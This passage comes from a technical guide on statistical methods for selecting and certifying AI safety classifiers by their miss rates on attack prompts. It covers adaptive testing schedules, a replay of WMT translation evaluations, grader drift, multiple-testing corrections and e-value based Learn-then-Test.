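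With 3,200 gradings this limit is about 94, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 5% would take around 100,000 gradings. The limit for Sequential Halving is $3\log_2 K \exp\left(-T/(8 H_2\log_2 K)\right)$, and lowering it to 5% would take about 780,000. These bounds are so loose because they ignore the low variance of rare misses, as Hoeffding's formula does, and because they add up the worst cases of many comparisons. A developer can use $H_2$ to see which gaps make the choice difficult, but should estimate the chance of error by simulating the schedule with plausible miss rates.

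### Counting the cost of prompts

The budget so far has covered only gradings. Equal allocation needs 200 prompts, which all sixteen candidates share. Halving needs 750 distinct prompts, because each finalist must face a new one for every grading, and Successive Rejects needs 553. The extra prompts make no difference if the developer already has thousands of recorded attacks, but they reduce the advantage of dropping candidates if people have to write each prompt.

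Suppose writing one prompt costs as much as $c$ gradings. Under equal allocation, each prompt costs $16 + c$, because all sixteen candidates need a grading on it. Halving uses 3,200 gradings for 750 prompts, or about 4.27 per prompt, so each prompt costs $4.27 + c$. For the same total spending, the finalists under halving therefore face

$$\frac{16 + c}{4.27 + c}$$

times as many prompts as they would under equal allocation. For Successive Rejects, 5.77 replaces 4.27.

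| Cost of writing a prompt, in gradings | Sequential Halving | Successive Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When writing prompts accounts for nearly all of the cost, the ratio approaches 1. Grading then adds little, so the developer may as well send every prompt to every candidate.

The first round of halving also becomes riskier when each prompt uses more of the budget. If each prompt uses as much of the budget as ten gradings, and the whole budget still equals 3,200 gradings, equal allocation can use 123 prompts and halving can use 224. Halving would have to drop eight candidates after only 15 prompts. The chance of losing the best candidate in that round rises from 0.6% to between 3% and 9%, depending on how much the candidates' misses overlap.

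A gentler schedule would keep all sixteen candidates for the first 50 prompts, eight for the next 50 and four for another 71. It uses the same budget and tests the last four on 171 prompts each, which is fewer than the two finalists get under the halving schedule but about 40% more than under equal allocation. The first cut is as reliable as it was when prompts didn't count against the budget.

### A replay of 290,000 human evaluations

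The largest test of these methods on human judgements comes from machine translation. WMT, a yearly conference in that field, runs a competition in which people score the output of many systems. Zouhar and colleagues used the data from 2023 to 2025, which cover 37 campaigns, each for one pair of languages in one year. An average campaign had 15 systems and 570 texts. People had scored every system on every text, giving about 290,000 evaluations across all campaigns.

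With complete data, the researchers could replay each campaign as if the budget had been smaller. Whenever a method chose a system to test, it received the score a person had given that system on the next text. Every system started with five texts. They then compared the ranking from the partial data with the ranking from all the data, repeating this with 100 random seeds and many budget sizes.

Their measure is a weighted version of Kendall's rank correlation, which checks whether each pair of systems is in the right order. If $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a pair in the right order and −1 for a pair in the wrong one, and $\omega_i$ is the weight of system $i$, the correlation is

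$$\tau_\omega = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \omega_i\,\omega_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} \omega_i\,\omega_j}.$$

The weight is 1 divided by the square of the system's rank. Swapping the two best systems therefore counts about 2,000 times as much as swapping the ninth and tenth. The table also gives two other versions, one that mainly counts the top three and one that treats all ranks equally.

| Method | Mostly the top system | Mostly the top three | All ranks equally |
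|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 0.924 | 0.905 | 0.892 |
| Successive Rejects | 0.949 | 0.923 | 0.878 |
| Sequential Halving | 0.937 | 0.898 | 0.834 |
| Dropping the worst system when a test shows it is worse | 0.931 | 0.913 | 0.898 |
| Sampling by rank | 0.951 | 0.926 | 0.885 |

A correlation of 0.924 means that 3.8% of the pairs, by weight, are in the wrong order, and 0.949 means about 2.5%. Successive Rejects made about a third fewer errors near the top than equal allocation did, but it ordered the whole field slightly worse because it stopped testing the weak systems early.

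Halving did worse than Successive Rejects on all three measures, and worse than equal allocation on two of them. It probably eliminated some good systems in its first round, when the smaller budgets allowed only a few texts per system. A developer who wants a shortlist of three for new attack campaigns should prefer Successive Rejects, or stop halving while more than three candidates remain.

Sampling by rank picks the next system to test at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by the system's current rank, so it never drops a system for good. Zouhar and colleagues prove that if the scores of all systems vary equally, the best probabilities are proportional to the square root of the weights in the correlation. Weights of $1/\text{rank}^2$ therefore lead to probabilities proportional to $1/\text{rank}$. Successive Rejects divides the budget in almost the same way, because its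 formula makes a candidate's gradings inversely proportional to the position in which it leaves. In the running example, sampling by rank would give the second candidate about 473 gradings and the last one 59, compared with 553 and 70 under Successive Rejects. The only large difference is for the leader, which would get about 947 gradings instead of 553. The similar division of gradings probably explains why the two methods scored almost the same.

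Sampling by rank suits a developer who doesn't know how long the money will last, since testing can stop at any point. But it would need 947 prompts for the leading classifier, so it loses even more of its advantage than halving does when prompts are expensive.

The replay's results are hard to carry over to classifiers for two reasons. The final ranking comes from the same scores that the methods draw on, so every method gets a perfect correlation once it has used all the data. A replay also limits how often a method can test one system, as Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge. They ran further tests on artificial data with 50 systems and 500 items. When each result was either right or wrong, equal allocation scored 0.938, Successive Rejects 0.961 and sampling by rank 0.979.

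When misses are rare, each test result also gives less information than a translation score from 0 to 100. A classifier with a 5% miss rate has a 77% chance of no misses on its first five attack prompts, and one with a 20% miss rate still has a 33% chance. A warm-up of five prompts would therefore be far too short for classifiers. The 50 prompts in the first round of halving are a more sensible minimum.

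### Easy items first

The replay also shows that the order of the test items can make a ranking worse. When Zouhar and colleagues put the easy texts first, the score fell from 0.949 to 0.749 for Successive Rejects, but only from 0.924 to 0.873 for equal allocation.

A small example with attack prompts shows the cause. Candidates A and B get the same 100 easy prompts. A misses 2 and B misses 6, so B drops out. A then gets 100 harder prompts and misses 12. Its overall miss rate rises to $14/200 = 7\%$, while B's stays at 6%. A table of average miss rates would put B ahead, although B did worse on the prompts they shared.

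With the hardest texts first, Successive Rejects scored 0.948, almost the same as with a random order. The averages are just as unfair, but they now make the systems eliminated early look worse than they are. Most of those systems really are worse, so the bias hardly changes the ranking.

Zouhar and colleagues correct for this with a simple model of difficulty. It treats each score as the sum of the system's quality, the item's difficulty and random noise:

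$$r_{x,m} = q_m + d_x + \varepsilon_{x,m}.$$

Here $r_{x,m}$ is the score of system $m$ on item $x$. The researchers estimate $q_m$ and $d_x$ from the available scores, use these estimates to fill in the missing scores, and average over the same items for every system. With the easy texts first, this raised Successive Rejects from 0.749 to 0.912. In the small example, B missed 4 percentage points more than A on the shared prompts, so the model predicts that B would have missed 16% of the harder ones. B's estimated miss rate becomes 11%, and A is ahead again.

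Adding fixed amounts is a crude approximation for miss rates. If B misses twice as many attacks as A at every level of difficulty, for example, the gap between them is wider on hard prompts than on easy ones. But the model has the advantage of using everything the developer knows about the dropped candidates.

The bias doesn't affect eliminations in either schedule, because all the remaining candidates have faced the same prompts at each cut. It matters when the developer ranks dropped candidates against survivors or considers bringing one back. Sampling by rank is more affected, because it constantly compares candidates with different numbers of results. Its score fell to 0.849 when the easy texts came first and recovered to 0.903 with the model.

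Shuffling the prompts beforehand, as in a race, avoids the bias altogether.

### Live use and drifting standards

After these simulations, WMT adopted the approach for its 2026 competition. WMT (2026) planned to stop using automatic scores to remove weak systems before the human evaluation. People would evaluate nearly all submitted systems, apart from broken ones, and dynamic sampling would make this affordable. In the description of a related task, WMT explains that weaker systems receive fewer and fewer evaluations as results come in.

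This use of dynamic sampling is relevant to developers who would otherwise let a language model choose which classifiers people test. The language model can wrongly remove a good candidate before any person has seen its results. With dynamic sampling, a person looks at every candidate, at least briefly.

However, the 2026 evaluation can't show how much the new sampling helped, because WMT changed the grading in the same year. It planned a contrastive evaluation, in which graders compare the output of several systems. If the top systems were more clearly separated than in 2025, either change could be responsible. To tell the two effects apart, WMT would also need to grade every system equally often under the new grading method, at least for a few language pairs.

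Live testing has a risk that a replay of old scores leaves out. Zouhar and colleagues warn that as weak systems disappear, graders see steadily better output and may change their standards. After two weeks of reading mostly refusals, a grader may mark as harmful a vague answer they might have let pass after reading many complete recipes for poisons.

Halving protects the choice between finalists from much of this drift, since people grade both in the same weeks. Drift would still distort the results if the developer compared the finalists' miss rates with a fixed limit or with those of candidates eliminated earlier. Zouhar and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller with methods that keep testing every system occasionally, because graders then continue to see weak output. They rely on more objective grading rules to handle the rest. A developer can also check for drift by mixing some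 early answers into later batches without telling the graders. If graders now judge 60 of 100 old borderline answers harmful, but judged only 45 of them harmful the first time, their standard has changed.

### Why no schedule is best for every set of candidates

Goldberger (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* that, with three or more candidates, no method can match a certain ideal in every case. This suggests that a developer may not find a schedule that is always at least as good as the alternatives.

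The ideal is called the static oracle. It knows all the true miss rates in advance and uses them to work out the best fixed share of the budget for each candidate, but it still has to name the winner from the test results. As the budget $T$ grows, its chance of a wrong choice shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Gamma T}$, and a larger $\Gamma$ means faster progress. Goldberger shows that for any method, there is some set of true rates on which its $\Gamma$ is at most

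$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{\ln K}{8}}$$

times the oracle's. For 16 candidates this is about 0.74, so in that case the method needs at least 35% more gradings than the oracle to reach the same very small chance of error. The proof covers yes-or-no results as well as many other kinds. For results that follow a bell curve with a known spread, a sharper version of the formula gives a factor of 2.1 for 16 candidates, which means more than twice as many gradings.

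The proof compares several situations that could, with bad luck, produce the same test results. In one, the developer can find the best candidate only by testing the first two heavily. In each of the others, a different candidate is best, and the developer has to test that one heavily. The oracle knows which situation it is in, so it can concentrate its gradings on the candidates that need them. Any real method has to spread its gradings over all the possibilities, so it does worse than the oracle in at least one situation.

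The problem changes when the developer fixes the permitted chance of error instead of the budget. Goldberger notes that as this chance shrinks towards zero, the average number of tests needed by a method called Track-and-Stop approaches the smallest possible in every case.

The result is about very large budgets, and its proof uses extreme sets of rates, with some gaps many times larger than others, so it doesn't show that Successive Rejects or halving is a poor choice for classifiers. Goldberger also cites earlier work by Carpentier and Locatelli, who found that the guarantee for Successive Rejects, which has the form $e^{-cT/(H_2 \ln K)}$ for some constant $c$, is about as good as a guarantee in terms of $H_2$ can be.

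The developer needs some idea of the gaps between candidates to choose a schedule. The running example suits halving because half of its candidates are poor. If all fifteen rivals had a miss rate of 8% instead, halving would eliminate the best candidate in the first round about one time in five, even with 50 gradings each on separate prompts. Successive Rejects would remove only one candidate in its first round, after 70 gradings each. If a replay of old attacks suggests that most candidates are close together, slow elimination is safer, but if it shows a clear group of weak ones, the developer can drop them quickly.

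### When some candidates cost more to test

Both schedules count gradings as if they all take the same time, which is often untrue for classifiers. A grader needs a few seconds for a refusal but may need half an hour for a long technical answer that got through, so a candidate that lets more answers through takes longer to grade. The developer doesn't know in advance how long grading will take, because that depends on the results.

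*Learning with a Budget* (Li and Cheung, 2026) adapts Sequential Halving to this situation. Each phase gets a share of the available resources, such as hours of expert time, instead of a fixed number of tests. Within a phase, the method tests the remaining candidates in turn, so they all get about the same number of tests, and it tracks how much of each resource it has used. The amount a test uses may be random and unknown, and there can be several resources with separate limits. Ordinary halving is the special case in which every test uses one unit of a single resource.

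Suppose the developer has 160 hours for grading and gives each of the four rounds 40 hours. If a grading takes three minutes on average in the first round, grading all sixteen candidates takes 48 minutes per prompt, and 40 hours cover 50 prompts. The last two candidates let fewer answers through, so a grading might take only two minutes. The final 40 hours then cover 600 prompts, instead of the 400 they would cover at three minutes per grading. A schedule that divided the budget by number of gradings instead of hours would have left part of this time unused.

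Li and Cheung prove that their method comes close to the lowest possible chance of error. They also find that the problem can be harder when the time each test takes is random than when it is fixed at the same average, for example when a test takes either no time or a full unit. A run of long tests can then use up a phase's share of the budget before producing much information. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping a few hours in reserve for each phase.

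Some prompts can also take longer to score than others. Zouhar and colleagues sorted texts by estimated difficulty divided by scoring time, so that people scored hard but quick texts first. With their model of difficulty, Successive Rejects rose from 0.950 with a random order to 0.956, and sampling by rank rose from 0.950 to 0.962. Equal allocation gained more, from 0.924 to 0.942, so choosing better items can provide part of the benefit of better allocation. For attack prompts, the developer would need to guess the difficulty beforehand, perhaps from how many older classifiers each prompt got past.

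Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, study tests in which a person compares answers from two language models and picks the better one. Each model has a known price per answer, and the aim is to find the best model with a set confidence at the lowest total cost. The method assumes that one model beats each of the others more than half the time. It doesn't assume a full ranking, because real preferences can form a cycle. In one set of votes on image tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

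They show that comparing a weak model with a cheaper, decent model can rule it out at lower cost than comparing it with the best one. Suppose the weak model costs 1 unit per answer. It wins 20% of its comparisons with the best model, which costs 5 units per answer, and 25% of its comparisons with a decent model, which costs 1. A comparison with the best model gives about 1.5 times as much evidence but costs three times as much (6 units rather than 2), so comparisons with the decent model give about twice as much evidence per unit spent. As the permitted chance of error shrinks, the cost of their method approaches the lowest possible.

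Asking a grader to choose between two answers works less well for comparing miss rates. In the running example, the best candidate and a rival with an 8% miss rate both stop the same 91% of attack prompts, so the grader would see two refusals on those prompts and couldn't tell which candidate is better.

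## Certifying miss rates across many candidates and repeated looks

After elimination finds the strongest candidates, the developer may still need to certify that their miss rates are below a limit, which is 10% in the running example. The candidates at 5% and 8% meet this limit, and the other twelve don't. The developer wants a rule that rarely approves a candidate whose miss rate is above the limit.

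*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for this, designed for choosing the settings of a trained model, such as the score above which an image classifier reports an object. For each candidate, the developer tests the null hypothesis that its miss rate is above the limit. The developer certifies the candidate only if the results are strong enough to reject that hypothesis, so a good classifier with too few gradings is not certified.

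For yes-or-no gradings, the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. A candidate with a miss rate of exactly 10% would miss 20 of 200 attacks on average, and the chance that it would miss 10 or fewer is

$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{200}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{200-k} \approx 0.008.$$

A candidate with a higher miss rate would do this well even less often, so the figure is an upper bound for every miss rate above the limit. If the developer had only this candidate, a p-value of 0.008 would be enough to certify it at the 5% level. But with 16 candidates, there are more chances for a bad one to pass by luck.

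The certificate covers only attacks like those in the test. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) reviews the method for wireless networks and limits its guarantee to "nominal conditions", in which later data come from the same population as the test data. This condition no longer holds when attackers adapt to the classifier.

### Four corrections on one set of p-values

Suppose eight candidates were each tested on the same 200 attack prompts, and the developer allows a 5% error rate. The last column gives each candidate's rank in an earlier replay of recorded attacks.

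| Candidate | Misses | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Place in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.0014 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 0.0035 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 0.0081 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 4 |
| D | 11 | 0.0168 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 3 |
| E | 13 | 0.057 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 6 |
| F | 15 | 0.14 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 5 |
| G | 18 | 0.37 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 7 |
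| H | 24 | 0.86 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 8 |

The Bonferroni correction uses the same threshold for every candidate, $0.05/8 \approx 0.0063$, and certifies A and B. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (Roquain, 2010) gives the short proof. Each bad candidate's p-value falls below the threshold with probability at most 0.05/8, so the expected number of false approvals is at most 0.05. The chance of at least one false approval can't exceed that expected number, so it is also at most 0.05.

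Holm's procedure tests the candidates in order of p-value, smallest first, starting with the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/8. After each approval, it divides the 5% among the remaining candidates, so the threshold rises to 0.05/7 and so on. It stops at the first failure. Here it certifies A, B and C. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%. If $m_0$ of the candidates are bad, all of them are among those remaining when the first false approval happens, so the threshold at that point is at most $0.05/m_0$. Holm certifies every candidate that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is its simplicity.

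In fixed-sequence testing, the developer must choose the order of the candidates without looking at the new results, then test each in turn at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. In the replay order, B, A, D and C pass and F fails, so the developer certifies the first four. The developer doesn't have to divide the 5% among the candidates, because a false approval can happen only if the first bad candidate in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But the order matters a lot, since the developer would have certified no candidates if F had come first.

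A fixed sequence most naturally suits one classifier at many thresholds, because the strictest setting should miss the fewest attacks. Angelopoulos and colleagues used fixed sequences to test 1,001 thresholds of an image classifier on 4,000 images, with an error allowance of 10%. Bonferroni would have required a p-value below 0.0001 for every threshold, and they found that fixed sequences were much better at detecting acceptable settings. If the developer isn't sure where the good settings are, the sequence can start at several points, with the error allowance divided among them.

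The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It certifies every candidate down to the last row of the table where the p-value is within its threshold. Here that is the fourth row, D, so A to D pass. The threshold in that row is 0.025, so if all eight candidates were bad, about $8 \times 0.025 = 0.2$ of them would fall below it by chance, which is 5% of the four approvals.

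As Roquain notes, Benjamini-Hochberg requires conditions on how the tests depend on each other. These conditions usually hold when tests tend to succeed together, as they normally do when candidates share prompts. A stricter version that works under any dependence divides each threshold by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac18 \approx 2.7$ and would certify only A and B.

### When a false approval matters

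Which of the two error rates to control depends on what happens to the approved candidates. If one of them will protect a public system without further tests, the developer should control the family-wise error rate. The developer can then be 95% confident that every approved candidate meets the limit, and can deploy any of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the developer may use the same data to choose among them, for example by picking the one with the fewest false refusals.

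Controlling the false discovery rate gives no such freedom. Suppose a list of ten candidates contains one whose true miss rate is 15%. If the developer picks from the list at random, the chance of deploying the bad one is 10%. If the developer picks the candidate with the fewest false refusals, the chance may be much higher, because a classifier that blocks less tends to have fewer false refusals but more misses. The false discovery rate is also an average over many possible lists, and Roquain warns that the share of false findings in a single list can be far from that average.

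For a shortlist, controlling the false discovery rate is usually enough, because later gradings will probably expose a bad candidate.

### Using the correlation that shared prompts create

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections protect against the worst possible dependence between tests. Candidates tested on the same prompts usually have correlated results, because a batch of easy prompts makes all of them look good. The chance of at least one false approval is then lower than these corrections allow for, so a developer who accounts for the correlation can use a less strict threshold.

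In 1955, Charles Dunnett published a method for comparing several options with one control. In the running example, the control could be a classifier that is already deployed, the incumbent, and 15 challengers would be compared with it. For each challenger, the developer divides the difference between its miss rate and the incumbent's by the standard error of that difference. All 15 differences include the incumbent's results, so if the incumbent does badly by chance, every challenger looks better. If all the candidates have similar miss rates and overlap equally, any two differences have a correlation of 0.5.

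To hold the one-sided family-wise error rate at 5%, Bonferroni requires a difference of 2.71 standard errors and Dunnett's method requires 2.57, so Dunnett's method needs about 8% fewer prompts for 80% power. The reduction is larger if the challengers resemble each other more than they resemble the incumbent, as several versions of one new design might. At a correlation of 0.9, Dunnett's threshold falls to about 2.1 standard errors and the reduction grows to about 30%.

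A developer can also estimate the threshold from the data by resampling the largest test statistic:

1. Draw as many prompts as there were in the test, at random and with repeats, and keep all the candidates' results on each prompt together.
2. For each challenger, calculate the difference from the incumbent in this sample, subtract the difference in the original data, and divide by the standard error.
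3. Record the largest of the 15 values.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed as the threshold.

Subtracting the original difference makes the resampled data behave as if no challenger were better than the incumbent. Keeping each prompt's results together preserves the correlation between challengers. If the 15 challengers were almost identical, the largest value would behave like the value for a single challenger, and the threshold would be near 1.64. If one person wrote many of the prompts, the developer should resample attackers, keeping all of each attacker's prompts together, instead of resampling individual prompts, as when comparing two candidates.

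Both methods rely on approximations that work poorly when misses are rare. The distribution of possible results is very skewed for a candidate with 5 misses in 100 prompts, and the estimated standard error is zero for a candidate with no misses. For final approval on a few hundred prompts, exact p-values with Holm's procedure are safer, though slightly stricter.

### Building an e-value for a 10% limit

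The corrections so far account for many candidates but not for the repeated looks that cause false eliminations in a race. An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter how often the developer checks it.

To build one for a candidate and a 10% limit, the developer starts at 1 and updates after each attack prompt. If the candidate stops the attack, the developer multiplies by $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.056$. If it misses, the developer multiplies by $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$. Each factor compares how likely the result is at a miss rate of 5% with how likely it is at 10%. For a candidate at exactly 10%, the average factor is

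$$0.90 \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.10 \times \frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.$$

For a worse candidate it is below 1 (about 0.989 at a miss rate of 12%). So the expected value of the product never exceeds 1 for a candidate that fails the limit, no matter how many prompts we test it on.

With 10 misses in 200 prompts, the e-value is

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{190} \times 0.5^{10} \approx 28.$$

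Certifying a single candidate at the 5% level requires an e-value of at least $1/0.05 = 20$. This candidate meets that threshold, so the developer can certify it. With 11 misses, its e-value would be only 13, which is too low.

With 16 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the bar rises to $16 \times 20 = 320$. A candidate with a true miss rate of 5% adds on average

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.0167$$

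per prompt to the logarithm of its e-value. Since $\ln 320 \approx 5.77$, it reaches the bar after about 345 prompts at this average growth. The number varies widely, with a standard deviation of around 180 prompts, because each miss cancels the gain from about 13 attacks stopped.

### Why the developer can stop at any time

The guarantee can be explained as a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and stakes it on the candidate being good, with the factors above as payouts. If the candidate's miss rate is at or above the limit, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't end with more than £1 on average, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop.

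Suppose the chance of ever reaching £20 were more than 5%. A gambler who left on reaching £20 would then average more than $20 \times 0.05 = £1$, which is impossible in such a game. The chance of ever reaching 20 must therefore be at most 5%. Statisticians call this Ville's inequality:

$$P\left(\sup_t E_t \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \leq \alpha,$$

where $E_t$ is the e-value after $t$ prompts and $\alpha$ the permitted chance of error. The supremum is the highest value the e-value ever reaches, so the developer can check after every grading. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, show that with a fixed error level, an approval can even rest on a past maximum. A candidate that reached 320 last week keeps its certificate if its e-value has since fallen to 150.

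This flexibility makes the test weaker at any single planned look. With 200 prompts, a single candidate passes the exact binomial test at the 5% level if it has no more than 12 misses. A candidate with a true miss rate of 5% has an 80% chance of passing. Its e-value has only about a 70% chance of reaching 20 by then, although the developer can keep testing if it doesn't. Hartog and Lei warn that e-values can be much weaker than the best p-values when the sample size is fixed. The binomial test is therefore the better choice for a developer who will look only once.

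The factors also have to suit the candidate's miss rate. Those above suit a miss rate of 5%, but the e-value of a rival at 8% would tend to shrink over many prompts, even though the rival meets the limit. With factors of 0.92/0.90 for each catch and 0.08/0.10 for each miss, the rival's e-value tends to grow, but it takes about 2,400 prompts to reach 320 because 8% is so close to 10%. The developer can calculate both e-values and average them, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. The candidate at 5% then needs about 390 prompts instead of 345. The developer must choose the factors before seeing the results they apply to, but may adjust them for later prompts.

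E-values also let the developer check for eliminations at any time during a race, not only at planned looks. To test whether one candidate is worse than another, the developer multiplies the e-value by 1.6 for each discordant prompt that counts against it and by 0.4 for each that counts in its favour. If the two candidates are equally good, both kinds of prompt are equally likely, so the average factor is 1. In the earlier race with four planned looks, the discordant prompts after 100 prompts split 16 to 1 against the candidates at 20% when compared with the best one. This gives an e-value of about 740, well above the 300 needed for 15 comparisons. The split of 16 to 2 that eliminated the candidates at 12% gives 295, just below the 300 needed.

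### Corrections made for e-values

Hartog and Lei analyse a version of Holm's procedure called e-Holm. The developer averages the e-values in every possible group of candidates and certifies a candidate only if every group containing it averages at least 20. The hardest group for a candidate contains it and every other candidate with an e-value below 20. If the other 15 candidates have e-values near zero, the candidate needs an e-value of 320, as under Bonferroni. If three of them are instead above 20, they drop out of the hardest group and the candidate needs only $13 \times 20 = 260$.

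For false discovery control there is e-BH, which Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, use in the sampling method described below. With $K$ candidates and a permitted rate $\alpha$, the developer finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th highest e-value is at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and certifies the top $k$. For 16 candidates and a rate of 10%, a single approval needs an e-value of 160, but two approvals need only 80 each. If the two highest e-values are 90 and 85, the developer can certify both, although neither could pass alone. Unlike Benjamini-Hochberg, e-BH works under any dependence between the candidates.

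### Choosing whom to test next

The original Learn-then-Test fixes every test and the length of testing in advance. King's College London (2025) describes this rigidity as a practical problem in safety-critical settings, where the cost of testing should be as low as possible. Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, replace the p-values with e-values, so that the results so far can decide which candidates to test next and when to stop. Each round has four steps:

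1. Choose which candidates to test, using all the evidence so far.
2. Test them, on shared prompts if convenient.
3. Multiply each tested candidate's e-value by the factor for its result, and leave the others unchanged.
4. Stop if enough candidates can be certified or the budget has run out, and otherwise start another round.

The rule in the first step affects how quickly the developer finds good candidates, but a poor rule doesn't raise the error rate. A candidate's e-value doesn't change when it isn't tested.

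The table shows how the e-values would develop in the running example if the misses exactly matched the true rates.

| True miss rate | After 50 prompts | After 100 prompts | After 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 8% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 12% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |
| 20% | 0.008 | 0.00007 | below 0.00001 |

Suppose the developer tests all 16 candidates on 50 prompts, the top eight on another 50, and the top four until one reaches 320. The best candidate reaches 320 after 345 prompts, for a total of $800 + 400 + 980 = 2{,}180$ gradings. Testing all 16 on 345 prompts would take 5,520. If the developer uses the whole budget of 3,200 gradings on the same plan, each of the last four can be tested on 600 prompts, which gives the best one roughly a 90% chance of being certified. The developer can also return to a candidate that started badly, since its earlier evidence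 still counts.

Zecchin and colleagues tried their method on choosing a policy for an agent trained on recorded data and on choosing instruction prompts for a language model. In both cases, it did as well as the original method with a small fraction of the testing rounds. How many rounds this saves for classifiers will depend on how many candidates are clearly bad.

### E-value posterior sampling

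Lin and colleagues (September 2026) propose a specific rule for the first step, called e-value posterior sampling. It treats the average growth of a candidate's evidence as an uncertain quantity. For each candidate $k$ without a certificate, it draws a random number from a bell curve,

$$\tilde\mu_k \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\frac{\ln E_k}{n_k},\ \frac{v_k}{n_k}\right),$$

where $E_k$ is the e-value, $n_k$ the number of tests so far, and $v_k$ a measure of how much the results vary. It then tests the candidate with the highest draw. Candidates whose evidence grows quickly get most of the tests, but one with few tests has a wide curve and sometimes wins the draw too. Certified candidates need no more tests, and later results never revoke their certificates.

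Lin and colleagues compare this rule with random choice among the uncertified candidates and with a greedy rule that always tests the one with the highest e-value.

| Experiment | Set-up | Permitted false discovery rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 50 hypotheses, each with a 10% chance of a real effect, 500 runs | 5% | far more real effects found than with random choice, and generally more than with the greedy rule |
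| Joke ratings | find the jokes with a negative average among 140, 500 runs | 10% | more found than with either rule for the same number of ratings |
| Watermarked text | find the watermarked texts among 500, 500 runs | 10% | well ahead of random choice; the greedy rule was better at first and fell behind later |

The false discovery rate stayed below the permitted level in the simulations and the joke experiment. For the jokes, Lin and colleagues used half of each joke's ratings to decide the right answer and drew the test ratings from the other half. They treated the ratings as independent, although one person could rate many jokes. Making the same assumption about attack prompts would be risky if the prompts came from a few prolific attackers.

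The watermark result suggests that the best rule depends on how many certificates the developer needs. The greedy rule finds the easiest cases quickly, which may be enough for a developer who needs only one classifier. Posterior sampling has a larger advantage when the developer wants to find every candidate that meets the limit.

Their theory gives a similar estimate of the number of tests needed. For each candidate that deserves a certificate, the bound on the number of tests includes the term $\ln(K/\alpha)$ divided by the average growth of the logarithm. For the best candidate in the running example, this is $5.77/0.0167$, the same 345 prompts as before. Other terms account for the tests used to distinguish good candidates from bad ones. The method chooses one candidate at a time, so a developer with human graders would have to adapt it, for example by drawing a batch of 50 gradings at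 once.

### Meeting two requirements at once

A developer may also want to certify that a classifier refuses at most 0.2% of harmless requests. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle several requirements by calculating a p-value for each one and using the largest. If a candidate fails a requirement, the p-value for that requirement is rarely small, and the largest p-value is small no more often. The developer therefore needs no extra correction for the second requirement, only the usual one for the number of candidates.

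Suppose one of 16 candidates misses 20 of 400 attacks and refuses 10 of 10,000 harmless requests. The p-values are 0.0002 for misses and 0.011 for refusals. The candidate fails because the refusal p-value is above the Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/16 \approx 0.0031$, even though attacks are much harder to collect than harmless requests. With 20 refusals in 20,000 requests, the refusal p-value falls to 0.0004 and the candidate passes. A developer should collect enough harmless traffic that the outcome depends on the attack results. With e-values, the developer uses the smaller of the two e-values.

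Pareto testing reduces the number of candidates the developer has to test. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) cover it in their monograph on Learn-then-Test, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*. The developer first uses pilot data to remove every candidate that another one beats or equals on both measures, which leaves the Pareto frontier. The developer then ranks the remaining candidates by how likely they are to meet both limits and tests them on new data in that fixed order.

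| Candidate | Pilot miss rate | Pilot false refusal rate | Result of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 0.15% | test second |
| Q | 6% | 0.08% | test first |
| R | 7% | 0.12% | removed, because Q is better on both |
| S | 12% | 0.03% | test last, if at all |
| T | 3% | 0.60% | test last, if at all |

The developer tests Q first because it is well within both limits. If Q passes at the full 5% level, the developer tests P at the same level. The order comes from separate data, so the developer doesn't have to divide the 5% among five candidates. A replay of recorded attacks could serve as the pilot for miss rates. If the replay ranks the candidates badly, the developer may certify fewer of them, but the error guarantee still holds.

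Angelopoulos and colleagues tested whether they could meet two requirements at once with an image classifier that may reject unfamiliar images. The classifier had to reject at most 5% of ordinary images, and the set of labels it gave for the rest could omit the right one at most 1% of the time. They searched about a million pairs of thresholds using 8,000 images and allowed a 10% chance that the chosen pair would break a requirement. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen pair did so about 10% of the time, as intended, and the classifier still rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection. They could search so many pairs because they used a graph to pass the error allowance from each approved pair to its neighbours, whereas dividing the 10% by a million would have left almost nothing for each test.

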